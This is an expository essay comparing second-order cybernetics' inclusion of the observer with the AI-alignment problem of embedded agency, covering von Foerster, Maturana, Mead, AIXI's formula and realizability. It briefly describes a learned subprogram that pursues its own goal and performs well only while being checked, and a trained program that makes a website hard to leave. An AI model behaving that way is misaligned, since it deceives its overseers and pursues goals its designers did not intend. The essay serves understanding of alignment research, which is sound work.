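# The observer in second-order cybernetics and the embedded agent in AI alignment theory

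## What are the two ideas, and what would count as anticipation?

Second-order cybernetics grew out of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies. Its founders, working from the late 1960s, held that a description of a system should include whoever is describing it. Embedded agency is a newer idea from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The name dates from 2018 and refers to the problem of how to model a reasoner that is physically part of the world it reasons about. The two ideas sound alike because both include someone or something that earlier theory left out. Whether the cyberneticians anticipated the AI researchers depends partly on the history and partly on what "anticipated" means.

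### Cybernetics and the turn to the observer

A thermostat is the usual example of feedback. It measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heater when the reading falls too low, and the heat then changes the next reading. Feedback is negative when the action opposes the deviation, as it does here. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heinz von Foerster (1991) described the general arrangement, in which something that acts, such as a motor or a muscle, is connected to a sensory organ whose signals act back on it. In cybernetics, a regulator is a system that keeps some outcome within bounds despite disturbances.

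In the 1940s engineers, neurologists, psychologists, anthropologists and economists were building similar models of such loops in different vocabularies. Bernard Scott's *Second-order Cybernetics* (2004) treats this overlap as a main reason for founding a common field. These people met at the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation's conferences on circular causation and feedback, which ran from 1946 to 1953, mostly in New York, according to the University of Illinois Archives. Participants included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. In 1948 Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines, named after the Greek word for a steersman. Von Foerster then suggested that the conferences adopt the word as their theme, according to the same archives.

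The group made von Foerster, a Viennese physicist and a newcomer, editor of its proceedings partly so that he would improve his English. He had joined the University of Illinois in 1949, and he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory there on 1 January 1958. According to Albert Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000), the laboratory relied largely on Air Force and Navy money for basic research and built machines as well as theories. One machine, the Numarete, used a network of light-sensitive cells and electronic switches to count the objects placed in front of it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was a professor at the laboratory, and the English cybernetician Gordon Pask and the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana came as guests.

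These people were neighbours of the first AI researchers and, to some extent, their rivals. Müller presents "bionics", the laboratory's catchword, as an alternative to "artificial intelligence", a term from 1956. He concedes that artificial intelligence did better in the long run. Scott, who worked with Pask and writes as a partisan, complains that AI based on symbols and rules later left other approaches short of funds.

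The dates of the turn to the observer are easy to confuse because three publications share the title *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*: a lecture by Mead, a book from 1974 and a short paper from 1979. Mead gave the lecture in 1967, at the inaugural conference of the American Society for Cybernetics, and it was published in 1968. She had left it untitled. According to Ben Sweeting's *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* (2025), von Foerster was editing the proceedings and supplied the title himself because he could not reach her on fieldwork.

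In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, Mead (1968) asked the members to look at their new society "as a system with certain requirements". She asked how many members they wanted and from which groups, how the membership would avoid growing steadily older, and whether the society should plan to dissolve in ten years. She had made much the same suggestion in 1955 to the founders of a society for general systems theory, who laughed at it. The 1967 version also received little attention, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' own account, *Context*. Sweeting judges her proposal broader and more practically grounded than von Foerster's later concentration on individual cognition and observation. That seems right, and it matters for the chronology because Mead asked a field to apply its ideas to itself, and her closing questions concern how to run a society rather than what an observer can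 know.

The observer became central over the next few years. At a conference in 1969, Maturana and von Foerster gave papers that, in Müller's reading, respond directly to each other. In 1973–74 von Foerster ran a course at Illinois whose students put together the book *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, and through that project he set out the distinction between first-order and second-order cybernetics. The wording usually quoted comes from his short paper of the same title (von Foerster, 1979), which calls first-order cybernetics the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics "the cybernetics of observing systems". He argued that a description needs a describer, whose own properties make the description possible.

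The distinction therefore dates from 1974, though other dates are defensible. Ranulph Glanville, a later president of the American Society for Cybernetics, dates the field's development to 1968–1975 in his encyclopedia chapter *Second Order Cybernetics*. Scott accepts 1974 but holds that cyberneticians had understood from their earliest discussions that it takes an observer to pick out a system as a system. On his account, von Foerster named and organized an idea they already had.

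Second-order cyberneticians also had no single doctrine. In a booklet that came with the 1974 book, von Foerster counted which authors used which terms. Paul Pangaro (2003) reports in *The Past-Future of Cybernetics* that of 40 authors, ten used "information", nine "systems" and seven "order". Later writers have also disagreed about what distinguishes first-order from second-order cybernetics. Howard Silverman (2023), in *Recursively Contextual Identity*, finds the distinction used for cybernetics applied to itself, for observed and observing systems, for two ethical and intellectual stances, and for two historical periods. The meaning relevant to a comparison with AI theory is the cybernetics of observing systems, in which the description also covers the cybernetician.

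The laboratory closed not long after the distinction was made. After 1969–70, a change in American law limited military research funding to work with direct military applications, which the laboratory's research did not have. Von Foerster sought retirement in mid-1974, and the university finished closing the laboratory two years later. He moved to California, and Müller writes that family therapists then took up his ideas, followed by management consultants and, from the mid-1980s, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann in his social theory.

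### AI alignment and the embedded agent

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. This is difficult because a system can end up pursuing a different goal. For example, a company that trains a program to keep visitors on its website longer may get one that makes the website hard to leave.

Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing systems. Agent foundations is the more mathematical part, in which researchers look for exact accounts of reasoning, choice and goals. They do this because nobody can prove much about how a machine will pursue a goal without first saying precisely what pursuing a goal is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did a good deal of this work in the 2010s.

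The usual mathematical accounts put the reasoner outside its world, with one fixed channel for observations and another for actions. A real machine is part of its environment and made of the same kind of components, and several familiar definitions stop working once a theory takes this into account. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018), gave these problems their current name. They published it as text and as a hand-drawn sequence, released a lightly rewritten preprint in early 2019, and substantially revised every version in August 2020.

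The problem is older than the name. Demski and Garrabrant's reading list includes Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 conference paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, so the word "embedded" was already in use. It also includes Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) and Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). In 2018, scattered problems about decisions, world models, delegation and the parts of an agent came under one heading.

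### The working vocabulary

A handful of notions recur throughout the comparison, and none of them needs more than school mathematics.

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its environment is everything it can affect or observe. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, and its environment is the flat and everything in it. In alignment theory the agent is usually the machine being designed, whereas the cyberneticians' observer is whoever distinguishes and describes a system, usually the scientist or the designer.

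A world model is a reasoner's internal representation of its environment, which it uses to predict events and choose actions. For example, a commuter knows that the low road floods after heavy rain, so on a wet morning she leaves early and takes the bridge. Her model has to leave out nearly everything about the town because it must fit inside her head.

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to the possibilities before seeing some piece of evidence, and Bayesian updating is the rule for changing them afterwards. For a hypothesis h and evidence e the rule is

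P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a man has lost his keys and thinks it 70% likely that they are in the kitchen and 30% likely that they are in his coat. He searches the kitchen and finds nothing, but if the keys were there, his search would miss them 20% of the time. The kitchen's score is now 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the coat's is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives about 32% for the kitchen and 68% for the coat.

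The rule only moves belief among the hypotheses the man considered possible at the start. If the keys are in the car but he initially gave the car zero probability, the rule will never lead him there, however long he searches, because zero times anything is zero.

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out. It is also text, so one program can take another as its input. A virus scanner, for example, reads the files of other programs to look for suspicious instructions, and it can read its own file too.

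The scanner that scans itself is a case of self-reference, which occurs whenever a statement, description or procedure applies to itself. Much self-reference is harmless, as when a library catalogue lists itself. But a remark such as "what I am now saying is false" creates a paradox, because it is false if it is true and true if it is false. Von Foerster saw that his own programme came close to this kind of paradox, since anyone who asks what the properties of an observer are is also an observer. He himself raised the example "I am a liar" in 1979.

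### Three claims in one word

Von Foerster drew his distinction 44 years before Demski and Garrabrant published. But someone who says that second-order cybernetics anticipated embedded agency could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest claim of anticipation is that the cyberneticians had already stated the same problem. Checking this requires comparing what each group wanted to put inside what, and which difficulty it hoped to address by doing so. Similar phrases are weak evidence. In 1991 von Foerster asked whether he was "apart from the universe" or "part of the universe", wording that would also suit embedded agency. But he counted this among the questions that no reasoning can settle, so that each person must choose an answer and take responsibility for the choice. Theorists of embedded agents take it as given that the machine is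 a physical part of the world, and ask what follows for its reasoning.

A bolder claim is that the cyberneticians reached some of the same results. Evidence for this would be a theorem, construction or method that alignment theorists later needed. There is at least something definite to examine, because von Foerster told his audience in 1979 that the conceptual pillars of a theory of the observer were already in place. He named two, a calculus of infinite recursions and a calculus of self-reference. For the second, he cited a 1975 paper by the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela.

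A result from first-order cybernetics, the study of systems described from outside, does not count as anticipation by second-order cybernetics. Similar ideas may also come from a shared source rather than from one group's influence on the other, because both groups had read the same logicians. Von Foerster discussed Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that systems of logic like Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's contain statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within them. Demski and Garrabrant's reading list includes an introduction to Löb's theorem, a later result in the same line of work.

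The remaining claim is that the earlier writers influenced the later ones. Resemblance, however close, cannot establish this. Influence leaves evidence, such as citations, acknowledgements, shared teachers, or an author who had read the earlier writers and was read by the later ones. It can also exist where the problems differ, since people often borrow an idea for a purpose its inventor never had.

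Earlier work can address the same problem as later work, and even reach the same results, while having little influence. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and botanists reached his results again around 1900, but his paper had very little effect in the decades between. The claims that cybernetics shared a problem with alignment theory, reached the same results, and influenced it therefore need separate tests, because evidence for the first would not establish the other two.

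## Why did cyberneticians say that the observer belongs in the system?

In an address to a congress of family therapists in Paris in October 1990, published in 1991, von Foerster gave two brief arguments for including the observer in the system. The first attacks a rule that he attributes to science. The second, which is much stronger, starts from the fact that anyone who studies the brain has to use a brain to do it. He had already made some of the same points in a short paper of 1979.

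### Von Foerster's two arguments

Von Foerster argued that what he called the principle of objectivity is nonsensical. This rule, which he said science demands, is that "the properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations". He reasoned that observing and describing are themselves properties of the observer, so a scientist who eliminated those properties would have no observation or description left.

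Von Foerster then turned to the brain. Physicians and philosophers had been writing theories of the brain since Aristotle, but he thought cyberneticians were the first to notice that it takes a brain to write one. A complete theory of the brain would have to explain everything brains do, including writing theories of the brain. It would therefore have to account for its own writing, and the writer would have to account for himself or herself. Von Foerster applied the same argument to cybernetics. Cyberneticians study circular processes of observing and acting, and they also take part in them, so they have to account for their own activity too.

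The idea predates second-order cybernetics. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Cybernetics Paradigm*, Mick Ashby (2022) quotes a 1955 journal entry by W. Ross Ashby, who later worked at von Foerster's laboratory. Ross Ashby suspected "a profound circularity in science" because he had to think with a mammalian brain and was likely to find in the world only what it let him find.

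In 1979 von Foerster argued against objectivity by asking how anyone could make a description without having properties that allow a description to be made. Nobody could, but this shows only that the observer must have such properties, not that the description must include them. For example, a camera can take a portrait without appearing in it.

Von Foerster told his Paris audience that he was presenting the rule "in its most brutal form", which more or less admits that he was overstating it. Scientists routinely report their instruments and methods, and they usually call a measurement objective if another competent person who makes it should get about the same result. This standard allows a scientist to say a great deal about the observer, and von Foerster's argument does not count against it.

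Von Foerster's 1979 paper uses obscenity as an example. American judges periodically try to list the properties that make a thing obscene. But if Mr X looks at a painting and calls it obscene, von Foerster said, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. This is persuasive about obscenity, but if Mr X says that the painting is two metres wide, we learn mostly about the painting. Von Foerster would need a reason to treat width like obscenity, and the example doesn't supply one.

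He also did not want to replace objectivity with subjectivity. He argued that the negation of a nonsensical proposition is also nonsensical, so "subjectivity" is no better, and that we should instead ask what the properties of an observer are. He dismissed the negation too quickly, because denying the rule means holding that an observer's properties may sometimes enter a description, which makes sense and is what he was recommending.

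The argument about the brain is much stronger. If a theory explains everything brains do, it must also explain how a brain could write that theory, because a brain wrote it. But this conclusion is modest. The theory can cover its author without mentioning her, just as a theory of digestion covers the digestion of the physiologist who wrote it. A narrower theory, such as one of how nerve cells fire, doesn't have to explain how people write theories.

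### The fear of paradox

Von Foerster thought the rule was nonsense and that scientists had kept to it because they were afraid paradoxes would appear once observers entered the universe of their own observations. He compared a paradox in a theory to the devil's hoof stuck in the door. He then listed the forbidden cases for his audience with mock horror: A implies B, B implies C, and C implies A; A implies B, and B implies A; and, worst of all, A implies A.

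Logicians have no trouble with any of these. If each of three statements implies the next and the last implies the first, then either all three are true or all three are false, and both possibilities are consistent. "A implies A" holds for any statement whatever. The liar paradox is a different case, since its sentence L amounts to the claim that L is false:

L ↔ not-L

A paradox of this kind requires a loop that reverses the truth value, and von Foerster's circles don't reverse it.

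He also seems to confuse implication with causation. In a thermostat, the temperature and the heater affect each other, but these effects follow one another in time, so no contradiction arises. A circle of implications does lack outside support. If the only reason to believe A is B, and the only reason to believe B is A, someone who doubts both has no reason to accept either.

Von Foerster had been more careful in 1979, when he asked whether his question about the observer would let back in the self-referring sentences that Bertrand Russell had tried to exclude with his theory of types. Russell sorted expressions into levels and allowed each to refer only to levels below its own, so that no sentence could be about itself. Von Foerster answered "Yes and No!" Self-reference does come back, but he trusted the new calculi of recursion and self-reference to handle it rigorously. His own work on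 recursion led to his idea of eigenbehaviour, the stable result of repeatedly applying an operation to its own output.

The diagnosis is weak as history. Von Foerster named no scientist who had excluded the observer for fear of paradox. Russell did worry about self-reference, but he was trying to secure the foundations of mathematics, and his levels did not concern laboratory practice. Experimenters have a more ordinary reason to keep themselves out of their results, since they know that people tend to see what they hope to see.

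Von Foerster also had a moral reason, which he seems to have cared about more. He called objectivity a popular device for avoiding responsibility, because it reduces the observer to "a copying machine", which nobody blames for what it copies. In 1979 he linked this evasion to people who say they were only obeying orders. In the Paris address he presented the question as a choice between seeing oneself as apart from the universe and seeing oneself as part of it.

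Requiring a description to include its describer raises another difficulty, because somebody then has to describe that describer, apparently without end. Yveline Rey, who interviewed von Foerster at the congress, asked whether she could go on to a third-order cybernetics. He replied that she could, but that it would create nothing new, because the second order already involves concepts that apply to themselves.

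That answer works well for a general theory of describers, which already covers the person who wrote it and so needs no further level. It is a poor answer if the description has to mention everything about its own making. A diarist who tries to record every act of writing her diary will never catch up, because each entry is another act to record. Mick Ashby rejects the answer for a different reason. He proposes a third order of regulation, in which an additional regulator keeps a self-monitoring machine within ethical limits.

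### What Maturana and Mead wanted

The best-known slogan of second-order cybernetics is Maturana's "Anything said is said by an observer." In 1979 von Foerster called this Maturana's first theorem and added the corollary that anything said is said *to* an observer. He reasoned that the two observers need a language and together form the nucleus of a society. Maturana had already said much the same as the corollary in *Biology of Cognition* (1970), where he followed the slogan directly with the remark that the observer speaks to another observer, who could be himself. Von Foerster also conceded that the slogan is close to a tautology, though he thought a tautology could be quite informative.

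Maturana's observer is a human being and so a living system, and he held that a biologist who explains cognition has to explain the observer as well. This turns the argument about the brain into a research programme, which Maturana thought he had carried out. He starts with living things that maintain their own circular organization. He then adds nervous systems that can interact with their own states, and organisms that influence one another's behaviour until they share a language. He ends with the observer, an organism that can describe its own describing.

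Maturana also drew a practical warning from it. Someone who watches a cat stalk a bird sees both animals. On Maturana's account, light physically changes the cat's sensors, and the cat responds to relations among its own activated sensors. It is the observer who describes the cat as having a representation that means "bird". Scientists who forget this will credit the nervous system with meanings that occur only in their own descriptions. Maturana thought this mistake was even harder to notice with machines, because whoever describes a machine supplies the theory that ties its parts together and then imagines having found that theory in the parts. One can heed this warning without accepting anything that von Foerster said about objectivity.

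Maturana's justification for the theory is less convincing. He wrote that he spoke as an observer, and that each of his statements rested on the whole theory, which explained why he could make the statement. A theory of cognition needs to account for its own author, but a false theory could do so too, so this is weak evidence that Maturana's is true.

Mead's demand was different again, because she asked cyberneticians to act. She suggested that their new society should study itself. People at the first conferences, she said, had hoped for a common language in which several disciplines could work on human problems. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she told the society in 1967, in a passage that the American Society for Cybernetics has reprinted. Her suggestion drew on her memory of a wartime exchange with Bateson, then her husband, about planning an organization in relation to its purposes.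 Sweeting thinks this may have been a 1944 letter in which Bateson worked out how fast a school of anthropology could admit newcomers without losing its way of thinking.

Her listeners and successors drew different lessons from her. According to Sweeting, Klaus Krippendorff, who was in the audience, thought she was asking cyberneticians to take responsibility for how their systems were changing society. Glanville thought she was asking them to be consistent, and from 2010, while he was president, the society ran its conferences as structured conversations.

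A society of cyberneticians has members, growth and feedback, so if cybernetics applies to systems of that kind, it applies to the society. Mead's proposal can be defended this way without attacking objectivity. It also has an advantage over von Foerster's version, because a society can try it and find out whether it helps.

### Must a description mention its author?

Whether a description has to include its author depends on what it is about and what happens when people read it.

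A star catalogue lists the positions and brightnesses of stars. An astronomer who compiles one by eye from northern Europe will miss the faint stars and those too far south to rise, so careful users want to know where and how it was made. The Earth's motion round the Sun also shifts a star's apparent position by up to about 20 seconds of arc over the year, and astronomers calculate this shift and correct for it. They take account of the observer's location, motion and instruments largely so that they can remove their effects from the result. But they don't have to describe the observer's brain, and the stars' positions don't depend on anyone listing them.

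A theory of vision is partly about its author, because she can see. Suppose a psychologist claims that no human can tell red from green, based on an experiment in which she sorted red and green cards by eye. Applying the claim to her exposes the mistake, because if it were true, she could not have done the experiment.

Studying observers can also reveal gaps in their observations that they would never notice by looking. Von Foerster's example was the blind spot, the patch of each eye's visual field in which we see nothing. Nobody experiences it as a dark hole, so "we do not see that we do not see". He called this a second-order deficiency, and it is probably his best reason for studying observers. Still, a theory of vision can explain everyone's blind spot without referring to any particular observer.

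Publishing an economic forecast is itself an event in the economy. If a central bank announces that it expects a recession, firms may postpone investment and so help to bring one about. A forecaster who ignores the effect of the announcement can be wrong for that reason alone. If the forecast will be published, the forecaster therefore has to include the act of publishing and the public's response to it, but not personal traits such as eyesight.

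Mick Ashby gives a related example from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee generally meets every six weeks. If the committee decided not to meet again for six months, that decision should affect the rate it sets today. The committee has to consider its own timetable, even though it fully controls that timetable.

So a description doesn't have to mention its author just because it has one. To conclude that it must, we need a further premise, for example that the author is part of the subject, or that publishing the description changes the thing described. Glanville's *Second Order Cybernetics* makes the milder demand that the observer's role be "appreciated and acknowledged rather than disguised", which an honest account of methods would often satisfy.

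Von Foerster could fairly reply that he was thinking mainly of society. He said in 1979 that the central problems of the day were societal, and his conclusion was about social cybernetics. A sociologist belongs to a society, and her findings can change how its members behave, so the missing premises are often true in her case. His argument is much stronger for the social sciences than for astronomy, but he stated it as though there were no difference.

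### The observer without a purpose

Mick Ashby, a cybernetician who wants the field to return to the science of regulation, mainly objects that von Foerster's observer is too abstract to be useful. He compares a pure observer, whose only purpose is to observe, to someone meditating so deeply, with open, unfocused eyes, that he neither reacts to what he sees nor remembers it. Real observers have jobs, and Ashby would rather call them modellers or auditors. He also argues that the definition has hardly any limits, because "observing systems" could refer to any activity that requires observations. In his view, this ambiguity opened cybernetics to philosophers and divided the field.

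His alternative starts with a regulator that has a purpose, a model of what it regulates, a way to choose actions and a channel for carrying them out. The observer only supplies the model with data. A second-order regulator also keeps a model of itself. For example, a robot with two arms might detect that one has failed and try to finish its task with the other. This definition is much more definite than "the cybernetics of observing systems", and an engineer could build such a regulator. But it leaves out most of what von Foerster cared about, because it again omits the robot's designer.

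The charge of purposelessness is also partly unfair. In 1979 von Foerster endorsed Gordon Pask's distinction between a first-order observer, who enters a system by stipulating the system's purpose, and a second-order observer, who enters it by stipulating his own. Von Foerster wanted observers to stipulate their own purpose because otherwise somebody else would determine one for them. Maturana's observer is a living creature who has to keep himself alive, and his cognition serves that end.

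The complaint is still partly right. Von Foerster defended the observer's freedom to choose a purpose but did not explain how that choice affects what the observer should record. Ashby explains this better. He observes that a neurologist and a butcher may both need a model of a pig's brain, but the neurologist's has to be far more detailed. Which facts about the observer matter also depends on the purpose. An astronomer who uses an old star catalogue to look for stars that have since appeared needs to know where its compiler worked and how faint a star he could see, but a sailor who steers by its bright stars does not.

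## What becomes difficult when an AI agent is part of its environment?

*Embedded Agents*, the opening post of Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 series, explains the difficulty with two cartoon characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he can hold every game it might be in his head, and he knows exactly how each would respond to any buttons he pressed. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game.

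Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller for acting on it from outside, and her choices are themselves events in that world. Her mind is far too small to hold a complete model of it. She can change how she thinks, for better or worse, and parts of her can go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant felt they understood how Alexei works and wanted to understand Emmy equally well.

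"Embedded Agency" bases its account of Alexei on AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is defined by a formula that no computer can calculate exactly. Most of Emmy's difficulties correspond to some part of the formula that she can't use.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step k AIXI sends out an action aₖ and gets back an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by the final step, m. Its rule is

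aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each max or Σ ranges over whatever stands in the round brackets after it, and the rule is easiest to read from the right.

Each program q is one guess about what the environment is. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ selects the programs that would turn these actions into exactly these observations and rewards, which rules out any program whose output doesn't match what AIXI has already seen. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight, which halves with every extra bit.

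The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what might happen next, and each max picks the best action at that step. AIXI works backwards from the last step to the present one. The final "arg max" returns the best action, whereas "max" would return the reward that action earns.

For example, suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the past, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter program is four times as probable. If the shorter program is correct, the left button earns 1 point and the right button earns nothing. If the longer program is correct, the left button earns nothing and the right button earns 10 points. The left button scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and the right scores 1/32 × 10 = 0.3125. AIXI therefore presses the right button, although this will probably earn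 nothing.

The weights come from the Solomonoff prior, which is defined using a universal computer that runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses. A particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n), so a short program is more likely than a long one. The prior probability of a series of observations is the chance that the computer prints it. This expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, in numbers. It also gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones, because a program can use later coin tosses as its source of chance.

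To apply the rule exactly, AIXI would have to know what every possible program prints. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify the ones that run forever without printing anything more. So no computer can run AIXI. A computer could run any single environment on AIXI's list, which means that AIXI can't be on its own list. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it reasons as though it dealt with its environment from outside, and they also compare it to someone playing a video game.

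### Four things the formula leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant write that embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Each of these four properties conflicts with something Hutter built into AIXI.

In AIXI's formula, actions go into q, and observations and rewards come out, so AIXI can compare two actions by keeping q the same and changing the input. A real machine can also affect its observations through channels that aren't on its list of actions. If a robot's processor heats up when it plans hard, for example, the heat can disturb its thermometer, so planning changes what the robot observes.

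An agent faces a harder problem when its environment contains a copy of it. Suppose two robots run the same program on the same information, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other. An agent that reasoned like AIXI would compare cooperating with defecting by varying its own action while holding the other robot's fixed. But the two robots always do the same thing, so its comparison would include outcomes that can't occur. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether Emmy, as one of the robots, should act as though she controlled both.

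The agent's size matters because the last sum in the formula runs over every possible program. An embedded agent can't store even one complete and accurate model of its world. The world contains the agent, so a complete model would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would already fill the agent's memory. Second-order cyberneticians met a similar difficulty when they required a description to include its describer, but the embedded agent is limited by storage.

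Self-improvement conflicts with an assumption behind the chain of max signs in AIXI's formula. When AIXI plans for step m, it assumes that its later self will choose the action that maximizes the same sum of rewards. It can assume this because, as Wyeth and Hutter put it, AIXI's policy is fixed, so events can change what it does only by changing what it perceives. Emmy, by contrast, might rewrite her own reasoning tomorrow or suffer a blow to the head, so she needs some reason to expect that her later self will still want what she wants now.

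AIXI lacks the last property, being made of ordinary parts. It is uncomputable and its environments are computable, so no arrangement of parts in any of them could be AIXI. Emmy is made of ordinary parts, which can break. Some of them may also pursue goals of their own, as happens when a program that searches for good solutions finds another program that does its own searching.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these four complications overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. Her world is also much larger than she is, so it can contain copies of her, which would blur the boundary between her actions and everything else.

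One of the four difficulties, that the agent is too small for its world, isn't unique to embedded agents. A chess computer stands outside its game, and the moves are perfectly clear, but it is still far too small to work through every possible continuation. An embedded agent also can't escape the problem by getting a bigger memory, because that memory would be part of the world too.

### When the truth is not on the list

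A small agent will usually have to reason with a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one. Statisticians use "realizability" for the assumption that the reasoner gives the true environment a probability above zero. This assumption failed for the man who lost his keys in the car, because he gave the car no probability. Game theorists speak of a "grain of truth" when players give some probability to each other's actual behaviour.

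Some of what Bayesian reasoning promises survives this. Suppose we score a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that a lower score is better. A Bayesian's probability for the evidence e is a weighted average over its hypotheses, where π(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h. An average of this kind is at least as large as any one of its terms:

P(e) ≥ π(h) × P(e | h)

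Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ P(e) ≤ −log₂ P(e | h) + log₂(1/π(h))

So the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most log₂(1/π(h)) bits, however long it forecasts. The derivation doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true. With the Solomonoff prior, the extra loss compared with an n-bit program is at most about n bits, so AIXI will predict nearly as well as any computable predictor in any world. This is why Demski and Garrabrant say we shouldn't necessarily think of AIXI as assuming that the world is computable.

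This guarantees little, as a simple case shows. A reasoner watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up one-third of the time and that it comes up two-thirds of the time. It starts with 50% on each. Every head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and every tail halves them. Since the coin is fair, the odds wander up and down without limit. The reasoner becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, later of the other, and never stops switching. Over the whole run it loses at most one bit more than the better of its two hypotheses, so the guarantee holds even though both hypotheses are bad.

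This reasoner is also badly calibrated. Events that a calibrated forecaster calls 67% likely happen about 67% of the time, but for this reasoner they happen half the time. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and a reasoner may misjudge hidden quantities or fail to identify what causes what.

The guarantees for actions are weaker than those for prediction, because the known results for AIXI all assume realizability. AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from the Solomonoff prior, but this is nearly true by definition. A modified AIXI, which sometimes picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it, eventually does as well as possible in any environment that behaves like a computer program with access to random numbers. Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether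 AIXI acts well outside these conditions. The prediction guarantee doesn't resolve this, because it covers only what the agent saw, while choosing well also depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Wyeth and Hutter examined what happens when AIXI's own actions are the unrealizable part. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to a single stream of actions and observations, which is the most direct way to put the agent into the world it models. They then considered a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the reward repeats that digit. They proved that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's model never reliably learns this rule, whereas the ordinary AIXI model, which takes actions as given from outside, does.

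Wyeth and Hutter show that the obvious repair can fail, but they are careful not to claim that it would fail in practice. They chose the actions adversarially, no computable sequence of actions would cause the same failure, and joint AIXI might never produce such actions itself. After a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to one, the joint model also eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken.

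### Four problems, and where cybernetics might help

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four research problems. They insist that these are parts of a single problem, but the division makes it easier to compare the subject with cybernetics, because the two fields overlap far more on some of these problems than on others.

"Embedded Agency" uses "decision theory" for the problem of how an agent can compare actions when its own action is a fact about the world that it may be able to work out in advance. In one puzzle, an agent that could take ten dollars reasons its way into taking five. The problem can be compared to the feedback that cyberneticians studied, but a thermostat's feedback loop unfolds over time, whereas the five-dollar puzzle arises before the agent has done anything.

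The problem of embedded world models offers the most promising comparison with second-order cybernetics. The problem is how an agent can represent a world that contains it and is larger than it. In a special case called naturalized induction, the agent has to learn where it is in its own model. Similarly, Maturana wanted a biology that explained the biologist, and von Foerster wanted a theory of the brain that accounted for the writing of the theory. Mick Ashby's regulator with a model of itself is even closer to the embedded agent because it is a machine.

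Robust delegation is the problem of building or becoming something more capable that still serves the original goals. The original agent may be unable to say exactly what it wants, or to check the work of a more intelligent successor. Second-order cyberneticians wrote little about intelligent machines of this kind. But Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to setting up an organization that will keep to its purpose over time, and Mead's wartime exchange with Bateson was about much the same thing. Neither Mead nor Bateson turned it into a method that an AI designer could use.

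Subsystem alignment is the problem of how an agent can avoid having parts that work against it. A search for a program that does well on a task may find one that has its own goal and does well only while someone is checking. Demski and Garrabrant's example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who want many other things. This problem seems to have no counterpart in second-order cybernetics, so any claim that the field anticipated work on embedded agency has to rest on the other three problems.

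A remark in Demski and Garrabrant's discussion of decisions is closer to von Foerster than anything in the list of problems. They noticed that correct answers look easy to researchers, and suggested that this is because a researcher always looks at the puzzle from outside. A researcher who imagines a different agent in the same situation has already divided the world into an agent and an environment where another agent could take its place. They considered whether this division might be only the researcher's invention, but thought that even if it was, there was still something to explain, because intelligent creatures do make decisions from inside the world.

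### Will real machines meet these problems?

An engineer might object that none of this will matter. No company will build AIXI, and people take the ten dollars without any theory of embedded agency. Human brains also evolved without anyone understanding these puzzles, as Demski and Garrabrant concede in a footnote.

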